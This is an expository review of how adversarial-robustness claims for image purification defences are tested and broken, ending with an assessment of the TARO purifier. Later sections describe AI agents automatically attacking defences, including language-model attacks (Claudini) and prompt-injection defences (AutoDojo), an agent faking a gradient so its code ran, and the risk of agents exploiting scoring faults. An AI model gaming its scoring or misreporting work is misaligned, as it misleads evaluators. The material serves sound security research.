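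A robustness claim can also be implausible before anyone attacks the defence. Bafna and colleagues' purifier keeps only an image's strongest frequencies. On MNIST, they reported over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels by any amount, although changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. They had attacked only the classifier behind the purifier. The purifier is fully differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked it together with the classifier. Their median attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier.

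Giving the attack more steps should never help the defence. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy, the attack had stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting accuracy against the number of steps until the curve is flat. For gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, this usually takes between 100 and 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that needed a million.

An attack can stop improving with more steps and still overestimate a defence's robustness. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy for their ensemble on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.01, after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and further steps did not lower it. Three random starts per image brought it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified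 image and works back towards the original, and after a few repeats accuracy was zero. PGD had converged at 10% only in the sense that more steps did not help. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' finding that 400 attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy no more than 200 did.

### Attackers who know more should do better

A white-box attacker can always ignore what they know about the model and run a black-box attack, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the defence is probably obfuscating its gradients.

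Gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomness, so against a purifier that adds noise they may do worse than even a poor gradient attack. The comparison then makes the poor attack look effective. Perturbations transferred from another model are also a weak test unless the two models are nearly identical. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claimed accuracy below roughly 50%.

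An attack designed for the defence should also clearly beat one that ignores it. Croce and colleagues made this one of their six recommendations for inference-time defences because the designers of two of the nine they re-evaluated had found the opposite. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen earlier defences, nearly failed this check. It blends the incoming image with 15 randomly chosen others, 60% to 40%, and averages the classifier's scores for the blends. In the designers' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.4% when the attacker ignored the blending and about 57% when the attacker took it into account. The code showed that the difference was small because the supposedly adaptive attack had computed several complete perturbations and averaged them, and an average of perturbations that each fail is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which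 reduced accuracy to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence.

ME-Net, a purifier that deletes a large share of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, had passed a more thorough evaluation. The designers' attack used BPDA but didn't average over the random deletions. When the attack averaged over 40 random draws per step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training. That 32% is lower than the same network's accuracy with adversarial training alone, which is over 40%.

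While looking for bugs in their attack, Tramèr and colleagues removed the purifier and attacked ME-Net's classifier directly. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on attacked images. So most of the 15% accuracy that the full defence kept under attack probably came from training on damaged images, and little from purifying images at inference. Removing one component at a time takes little effort, but few purification papers report doing it.

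### The loss and the random seed

During an attack, the loss should rise at most steps. If it jumps around, the gradient is accurate over too small a region to guide the attack. Xiao and colleagues designed a defence to cause this. In every layer, their network keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found that it changed abruptly within a thousandth of the pixel range. To smooth the loss, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

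A smooth loss can still be the wrong one to optimise. Yin and colleagues' defence has one detector per class and accepts an image if the detector for its predicted label does. Their attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if that detector was not the one for the predicted label. The attack could therefore raise the "truck" score of an image predicted as "frog", even though only the "frog" detector determined whether the image got through. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label at a time and targeted only its detector, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

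If a purifier uses random numbers, the tester should also run the attack with those numbers fixed. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason, and the attack probably contains a fault. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness and measure how much accuracy rises. For Mao and colleagues' contrastive purifier, Croce and colleagues measured 56.4% accuracy with a fixed seed and 58.4% without, so randomness contributed little. But in Liu and colleagues' tests of a DiffPure-style purifier, randomness accounted for most of the measured robustness.

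### Planting a perturbation for the attack to find

None of these checks directly measures how many perturbations an attack misses. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that does, by ensuring that each test image has a perturbation that changes its label. The tester keeps the whole defence except the classifier's last layer. For each test image, the tester draws random points well inside the budget and a few on its edge, then trains a new last layer to label the first group 0 and the second 1. The test counts only if the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. The original image then has label 0, and at least one image within the budget has label 1.

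The tester now runs the original attack on the altered network. If the attack fails on an image, it has provably missed an adversarial perturbation. The tester also runs a random search with about as many tries to check whether the task was too easy. If the defence includes a detector, an attack that ignores the detector could pass this test. The attack must therefore also pass a second version, in which it has to find a perturbation that the detector catches.

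Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and stronger attacks, which passed the test, broke the remaining two. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since real perturbations may be harder to find than planted ones. A noisy purifier makes the test harder to set up, because the new layer has to separate the two groups whatever noise the purifier adds.

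*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents software that monitors an attack as it runs, checks for six signs that the optimisation has gone wrong, and suggests a fix for each.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using any such list to decide whether a defence works. Some useless defences probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defences, including Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't satisfy them all.

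### The multi-resolution ensemble

A dispute over one recent defence shows that attackers make mistakes too. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a classifier that processes four versions of each image together. The versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and colour. The classifier also takes predictions from many of the network's layers, because when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers often still predict dog.

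A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no single layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, so that no class can win just because one layer scores it highly. Finally, it takes the third-highest adjusted score for each class. If an attacker raises one layer's score for "car", a different layer may then supply the third-highest score.

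Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training the figures were 78% and 51%, which they said were five and nine points above the best existing models. They also showed that attacking their classifier towards a chosen class, with no limit on the size of the change, produced an image that recognisably looked like that class. They argued that a model with this property should be robust.

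Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran several of the checks described above. The loss surface was full of spikes but became much smoother once they fixed the random numbers. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, the original attack found the planted perturbation for only 60% of images. So although the defence had behaved well with an unlimited budget, its evaluation was unreliable at 8/255.

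For their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on that copy and transferred them to the real defence. They averaged gradients over the randomness, refined the perturbations on the real defence, and repeated the refinement for images it still classified correctly. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on 100 test images fell to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

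Those last figures were wrong. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output, so the total change could grow by 8/255 per round. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any picture grey. Zhang confirmed the error by email in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The revised paper states the error and gives new figures within the budget. The code now includes a separate script that checks the saved images.

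| Stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| The same with adversarial training | about 78% | about 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues' copy from the public code, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first version (budget exceeded) | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Fort's own attack on a stronger 54-layer version | not given | over 20%, preliminary |
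| Zhang and colleagues, revised version | 11% | 14% |

Both sides' figures now support part of Zhang and colleagues' original argument. AutoAttack greatly overstated the robustness of the public version, whose measured robustness on CIFAR-100 fell from 48% to 14% once the attack was adapted to it. Fort's own figure for the stronger version is less than half of the AutoAttack figure, and about half of the figure he gives for the best adversarially trained model. But Fort was right that the first version's near-zero results were invalid. His description of the remaining robustness as "non-trivial" is also fair for CIFAR-100, as far as an upper bound can support it.

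It is not yet known how robust the strongest version is. Zhang and colleagues worked from the public code because the larger and adversarially trained models weren't available. Fort, who designed the defence, got the 20% figure from his own attack and calls it preliminary. Nobody has published an adaptive result for the version that scored 78% and 51%.

Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. He argues that some successful attacks within 8/255 changed what a person sees, which the budget is supposed to prevent. At a lecture he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model now labelled "road" and a sea labelled "mountain", with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people agreed with the model. If this happens often, measured robust accuracy is too low, but two selected images and a short list of answers can't show how often it happens. Someone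 would have to show people a random sample of originals and attacked copies, with all 100 labels to choose from. They would also have to repeat the test with attacks on an adversarially trained model, where the perturbations often resemble the target class too.

A simple comparison would have caught the original bug. The tester saves the attacked images and runs a separate program on them. This program subtracts the original images, checks that no value has changed by more than the perturbation budget, and classifies the attacked images again with new random numbers. Because the program shares no code with the attack, an error in one is unlikely to hide an error in the other.

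### Who does the testing

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. Few researchers re-evaluate published defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, one re-evaluated existing ones, and many of the re-evaluations share two or three authors. The work is also slow. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Breaking a single defence is rarely publishable, so researchers tend to wait until they can break eight or ten at once.

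This makes the job an obvious candidate for automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do it, and an earlier preprint of the same work (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers searched ten years of preprints, more than 600,000 papers, and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. After a few hours' effort on each, they could run only 46. Most of the rest depended on obsolete software or lacked instructions. Some papers contained several defences or had more than one implementation, which brought the total to 51. The researchers added 24 more from a Google self-study course, which re-implements published defences as clean, readable exercises.

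The agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images. The benchmark scores only the images, so it doesn't matter how the agent made them. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier would narrowly avoid counting as broken, because its robust accuracy is just over half its clean accuracy. Since the benchmark includes a few adversarially trained classifiers, even a perfect attacker probably wouldn't score 100%.

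The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Among single models, doing well on the exercises didn't guarantee doing well on the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, while the later Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

The agents in the preprint worked in four stages: get the defence running as a function from image to probabilities, make that function differentiable, try a single gradient step, then run PGD. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it tried an attack. Many defences altered the image with convoluted Python code that the agents couldn't make differentiable. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow,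 because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The later failures were more familiar. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent could take gradient steps but never worked out why they didn't advance the attack. In one case it wrapped the troublesome component and supplied a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which let the code run but was useless for the attack.

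### What automated attackers would change

Those figures come from models more than a year old, and agents have since become much better at programming. Current agents could probably score well above 37%, especially if outdated libraries were the main obstacle. Rerunning the same benchmark would not reliably show this, because attacks on several of its defences are published and newer models may have learned them. In the preprint, even giving an agent the published attack hardly helped, but that may no longer be true.

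The 2026 evidence comes from related problems. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of more than 30 attacks on language models and a script that scored new attacks under a fixed computing limit. Without human help, they produced attacks that outperformed all the existing ones. They did much worse without the library, so they were mostly improving and recombining known ideas. Tramèr and colleagues, and later Croce and colleagues, had found that known ideas were enough to break image defences too. But the agents in *Claudini* started with working code, so they skipped the stage at which many of the *AutoAdvExBench* attempts had failed.

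*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Five of the ten defences tested had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the automated attacks got past every one of these five except Progent.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks can't be automated, meaning that no single procedure works against every defence. Their thirteen cases support that. The agent's result doesn't conflict with theirs, because an agent that reads the code and changes its attack accordingly isn't following a single procedure.

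If agents become reliable, designers and reviewers could run one before a defence is published. In the preprint, model usage fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Testing diffusion purifiers would cost far more, because most of the expense is in running the defence. Lee and Kim put a single attack experiment at almost ten days on one graphics processor, and an agent would probably have to run several.

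An agent's successful attack on an image would show that the defence can be broken on that image, provided that a separate program had checked the perturbation budget and repeated the classification. This check matters more with an agent than with a human attacker, because an agent rewarded for low accuracy may exploit any fault in the scoring. An error like the one in Zhang and colleagues' code would be rewarded as if it were an excellent attack.

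As with a human attacker, an agent's failure to break the defence would not prove it robust, but testers could measure how often the agent misses perturbations that exist. They could give it copies of the defence with perturbations planted by Zimmermann and colleagues' method, without telling it which copies they were. If the agent found nearly all of the planted perturbations and none in the real defence, that would be better evidence of robustness than most purification papers now offer. The defence's accuracy under the agent's attack would still be only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

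## A worked assessment of one 2026 defence

In May 2026 Daniel Wesego and Pedram Rooshenas published *TARO*, a paper about a purifier called Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization (TARO). Followed by an ordinary classifier, TARO reportedly achieves 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost 15 points above the most robust model on the leaderboard. The paper describes its tests in enough detail to check much of this claim from the tables alone.

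### Optimising an image with a diffusion model

DiffPure adds noise once and then follows a fixed sequence of denoising steps. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, use the diffusion model only to measure how natural an image looks, and change the image by gradient descent. Their defence, Score-Opt, starts from the incoming image $x_a$ and lowers

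$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\sigma\epsilon)-x\|_2^2$$

where $D$ removes all the noise in one step and $\sigma$ is a randomly chosen noise level. NAPPure later used essentially the same loss as the first term of its objective. With enough steps, both clean and robust accuracy fell, because the image drifted towards more typical pictures and lost its own content. Penalising the distance from $x_a$ kept clean accuracy high but greatly reduced robust accuracy, since $x_a$ contains the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the distance between denoised versions of $x$ and $x_a$, so detail that the denoiser removes from both costs nothing.

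One version, Score-Opt-O, updates the image itself, and the other, Score-Opt-N, updates a noisy copy and then denoises it in one step. Score-Opt-N had 90.59% robust accuracy under BPDA, but 67.68% when the attacker approximated gradients through the whole optimisation with gradients through a single denoising step. Zhang and colleagues compared this approximation with exact gradients, and 261 of 512 ℓ∞ attacks succeeded with either. But they tested it on a defence with one optimisation step, and the defence they reported takes 20. Score-Opt also added little to a robust classifier. It scored 72.57% with an adversarially trained network, and their comparison table gives 72.46% for such a network alone.

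AAOpt, by Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, adds a model of the perturbations. It minimises

$$-\log p(x) - \lambda \log p_{pert}(x-x_a)$$

where $p$ comes from the diffusion model and $p_{pert}$ from a second network trained on perturbations that the designers generated. The purifier therefore prefers corrections that look like a perturbation being taken away. This could make it depend on the attacks in its training data, as FlowPure's PGD-trained version did.

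### How TARO combines noise levels

TARO denoises two noisy copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more. If the lower noise level is $t$, the higher one is $\sqrt{2t}$, clipped to an allowed range, so a level of 0.02 goes with one of 0.2. Call the two results the fine estimate $u_f$ and the coarse estimate $u_c$. TARO computes a target

$$x_{target} = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

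and takes a step that lowers $\|x_{target}-x\|_2^2$, treating the target as fixed. It does this 20 times while the noise level falls towards zero. TARO-2 uses two noise levels and TARO-3 adds one in between. TARO-2-AA and TARO-3-AA also include AAOpt's model of perturbations.

According to *TARO*, the coarse estimate removes more of the perturbation and the fine one restores detail. But TARO-2 uses $\gamma = 1.4$, which makes the target $1.4\,u_f - 0.4\,u_c$. If the fine estimate of a pixel is 0.50 and the coarse one is 0.40, the target is 0.54, which is further from the coarse estimate than the fine one is. This amplifies whatever the fine estimate keeps and the coarse one removes, including any perturbation left in the fine estimate. The paper's main proposition splits the target's expected squared error into bias and variance. This decomposition holds for every $\gamma$, so it doesn't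 explain why 1.4 should resist an attacker.

The paper's test of $\gamma$ suggests that the second noise level matters little. At $\gamma=1$ the coarse estimate cancels out and TARO-2 becomes a single-level method, yet its robust accuracy was still 85.93%, compared with 65.62% for Score-Opt-N under the same kind of attack. About 20 points of TARO-2's 23-point lead over Score-Opt-N must therefore come from something else, perhaps the falling noise level, the smaller steps, or an attack poorly suited to TARO.

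### The reported results

The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. The first three attacks have a budget of 8/255. The low-frequency attack has a limit on visible difference instead.

| Defence | BPDA | PGD, one-step gradient | AutoAttack, full reverse pass | Low-frequency attack (robust only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 90.23 / 81.36 | 91.21 / 64.96 | 89.84 / 74.22 | not given |
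| Score-Opt-N | 93.94 / 90.07 | 94.43 / 65.62 | not given | not given |
| AAOpt | 92.10 / 91.36 | 91.53 / 85.12 | 89.06 / 85.54 | 85.41 |
| TARO-2 | 90.62 / 88.90 | 93.41 / 88.27 | 90.62 / 71.09 | not given |
| TARO-2-AA | 92.88 / 92.49 | 92.61 / 86.91 | 91.01 / 87.50 | 90.10 |

Wesego and Rooshenas changed the defence's settings from attack to attack. TARO-2 started from a noise level of 0.5 against BPDA and 0.25 against PGD. TARO-2-AA used a learning rate of 0.1 and random noise levels against PGD, but a learning rate of 0.02 and decreasing noise levels against the low-frequency attack. Its 86.91% and 90.10% therefore come from two different configurations, and a real defender would have to pick one before knowing the attack.

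The PGD attack used for the headline figure takes 20 steps, with 20 random draws per step. Like the attack on Score-Opt, it approximates the gradient of the whole optimisation with that of one denoising step. Against Score-Opt-N, attacking with this gradient lowered accuracy by 29 points, compared with four for BPDA. Against TARO-2, it lowered accuracy by five points, compared with two for BPDA. Either TARO-2 has few adversarial perturbations to find, or the one-step gradient is poorly suited to finding them.

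Results from the full-reverse attack, which differentiates through the whole optimisation, support the second explanation, at least for plain TARO. The attack reduced TARO-2 to 71.09%, slightly below Score-Opt-O and below the best model on the leaderboard. The paper's discussion of this test mentions only TARO-2-AA, which kept 87.50%.

But the full-reverse attack isn't always stronger. Score-Opt-O scored 74.22% under it and only 64.96% under the one-step attack. The likely reason is the choice of AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against randomised purifiers. A low score under this attack is informative, but the 87.50% could be much too high. PGD with averaged, exact gradients would be a better test, and nobody has reported one for TARO.

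### What 128 and 64 images can show

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the full-reverse attack on 128 images and the low-frequency attack on 64, to limit the computation. If a defence classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For TARO-2, with $p = 0.7109$ and $n = 128$, the standard error is 0.040, or four percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of $p$.

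| Result | Images | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2, one-step PGD, 88.27% | 512 | 1.4 points | 85% to 91% |
| TARO-2, full reverse, 71.09% | 128 | 4.0 points | 63% to 79% |
| TARO-2-AA, full reverse, 87.50% | 128 | 2.9 points | 82% to 93% |
| TARO-2-AA, low-frequency, 90.10% | 64 | 3.7 points | 83% to 97% |

TARO-2's fall from 88.27% to 71.09% is about four times the combined standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. TARO-2 trails Score-Opt-O by only four images, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. The differences of 2.0 and 4.7 points between TARO-2-AA and AAOpt are both within the error, so the tests do not establish that TARO-2-AA is better.

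The low-frequency figure of 90.10% is an average over three trials of 64 images each, or 173 out of 192. If each trial used different images, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 3.7. The paper's ±1.5 for this result is the spread between trials. If the trials reused the same images, this spread reflects only the random draws and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of those 64 images.

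These ranges cover only sampling error, not the perturbations that the attack missed.

### Differentiating through an optimisation loop

Two appendices to *TARO* explain how an attack on this kind of purifier can go wrong. Suppose the purifier changes the image $z$ by steps of size $\eta$ down a loss $L$:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \eta\nabla L(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = I - \eta\nabla^2 L(z_i)$$

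The attacker has to multiply these Jacobians over all the steps. The second derivatives, $\nabla^2 L$, describe how the purifier's correction changes when the attacker changes the image. PyTorch, the software most researchers use, leaves them out by default because it returns the inner gradient as plain numbers, with no record of how they depended on the image. Each Jacobian then becomes the identity, and the attack is BPDA even though the code appears to differentiate through everything. Averaging over more random draws doesn't restore the missing term, but setting `create_graph=True` for the inner gradient does.

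*CLIPure*, by Zhang et al., reported 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a purifier that optimises CLIP's embedding of the image, up from a previous best of 71.7%. The appendices show that AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second derivatives. A variant with a diffusion model fell from 88.0% to 0.0%.

By this standard, the one-step attack behind TARO's own headline figure isn't good enough. TARO also has a complication that `create_graph` can't fix. Its code marks the target as fixed, an operation called stop-gradient, so that the purifier needn't differentiate through the denoiser. With plain gradient steps, the true Jacobian of one update is

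$$(1-2\eta)\,I + 2\eta\,J_{target}$$

where $J_{target}$ records how the target depends on the image. The stop-gradient hides the second term from the attacker too. What remains is a multiple of the identity, and since PGD uses only signs, the result is BPDA again. In the published algorithm for TARO-2-AA, the hidden terms include everything except the identity itself. An attacker has to leave the purifier's update as it is and lift the stop-gradient only in the attack's backward pass.

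Wesego and Rooshenas tested the effect of the stop-gradient by removing it from the target. Robust accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 88.27% to 86.51% for TARO-2, and from 86.91% to 85.86% for TARO-2-AA. They conclude that broken gradients don't explain the robustness. But removing the stop-gradient also changes the purifier's own steps, so the test compares two different defences. The attack's one-step approximation could also miss perturbations in both.

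Whether the full-reverse attack removed the stop-gradients matters a great deal. The paper describes that attack as differentiating through the complete trajectory, and TARO-2's large fall suggests that useful gradients did get through. If they also got through in TARO-2-AA, its 87.50% should be taken seriously, but if not, the attack on TARO-2-AA was BPDA. Comparing the computed gradient with the effect of a very small change to the image would show which is true.

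The low-frequency result needs the same check. The attack reduced DiffPure to 0.0%, but TARO-2-AA scored 90.10% in the same experiment. That is within three points of its clean accuracy in the other tests and above its 86.91% at 8/255. The designers also tested TARO-2-AA on perturbations made against DiffPure, and it scored 94.7%. That is no lower than its accuracy on clean images, so the transferred perturbations had essentially no effect, and the test provides little evidence of how TARO would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

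### An unusual result under the ℓ2 budget

Plain TARO-2 scored 69.21% under the one-step PGD attack with ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, compared with 88.27% against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. But one would expect higher scores under the ℓ2 budget, because the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations more than three times as long. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports exact-gradient attacks on three other purifiers, and all three were more robust under the ℓ2 budget. DiffPure scored 77.65% in ℓ2 and 41.76% in ℓ∞ when the evaluation averaged 50 purifications of each image.

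The reversed order doesn't prove a fault, because each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. An ℓ2 attack can change a few values a lot. With a perturbation of length at most 0.5, it can change up to 254 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by more than 8/255, and TARO might be unusually sensitive to such concentrated changes.

Wesego and Rooshenas suggest instead that ℓ2 perturbations are harder for the coarse estimate to correct because they are smoother and more spread out. But a perturbation of length 0.5 that is spread evenly changes each value by only 2.3/255, well inside the ℓ∞ budget. If their explanation is right, many of the successful ℓ2 perturbations are also valid ℓ∞ perturbations, and the ℓ∞ attack failed to find them.

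Anyone with the saved images could test this in minutes. The classifier got about 31% of images wrong under the ℓ2 attack, including any it already misclassified without an attack, compared with 12% under the ℓ∞ attack. If both attacks used the same images, and more than about 38% of the ℓ2 failures change no pixel value by more than 8/255, TARO-2's ℓ∞ accuracy must be below 88.27%. The remaining ℓ2 perturbations could be clipped and used as starting points for a new ℓ∞ attack. The full-reverse figure of 71.09% already closes most of the gap between the two budgets, though it doesn't restore the usual order.

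Adding a penalty on disagreement between the fine and coarse estimates raised TARO-2's ℓ2 accuracy from 69.33% to 89.05% at $\gamma = 1.5$. Its ℓ∞ accuracy with the same penalty was 87.82%, so one configuration did well in both tests. But both tests used the one-step gradient, and the full-reverse test didn't include this version. The higher accuracy may be because the penalty stabilises the purifier, as its designers say, or because it makes the one-step approximation worse.

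### Good practice and missing tests

Wesego and Rooshenas tested their defence more thoroughly than many designers of purifiers do. They used classifiers with no adversarial training, so a robust classifier can't account for the gains. They ran several kinds of attack on the combined purifier and classifier, reimplemented AAOpt with the same models and attack settings, and published an unfavourable result for plain TARO. They also state that the defence has no certificate. TARO-2 raised a WideResNet-70-16's average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1% on five types of natural image damage, including noise, snow and JPEG compression, and these results don't depend on the strength of an attack.

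The most important missing test is PGD with exact gradients, enough steps and several hundred images, run in both norms on TARO-2, TARO-2-AA and the version with the disagreement penalty. If TARO uses Adam, as Score-Opt does, the first update depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, which have no useful derivative. The attacker would then need a smooth replacement for that part of the backward pass.

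Longer attacks and larger budgets would help show whether the attack works. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* includes both kinds of check for two of its diffusion purifiers. Continuing the attack to 180 steps, on only 20 pages, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and the other's by 15. Rescoring the finished perturbations with 32 fresh random draws changed the results by at most 2.6 points. TARO's evaluation averages 20 purifications per image, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who can resubmit an image would succeed.

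Computing time is a weak reason to skip the main test. Five steps of TARO-2 take 1.38 seconds for 128 CIFAR-10 images on an A100 graphics processor, so the usual 20 steps should take about 5.5 seconds. At that rate, the forward passes for an attack on 512 images, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, would take about 25 hours. The backward passes might multiply that several times, but the attack would still take days on one processor, and checkpointing would keep the memory use manageable.

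As of early December 2026, nobody has published an independent re-evaluation of TARO. The closest comparison is the MEFA paper's test of a purifier that takes 1,500 noisy gradient steps to lower an image's energy, a learned measure of how unnatural it looks. A version of that purifier had 49.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacked using BPDA, but only 6.08% when attacked using exact gradients. TARO's loop is much shorter and uses a different model, so its accuracy might not fall as far.
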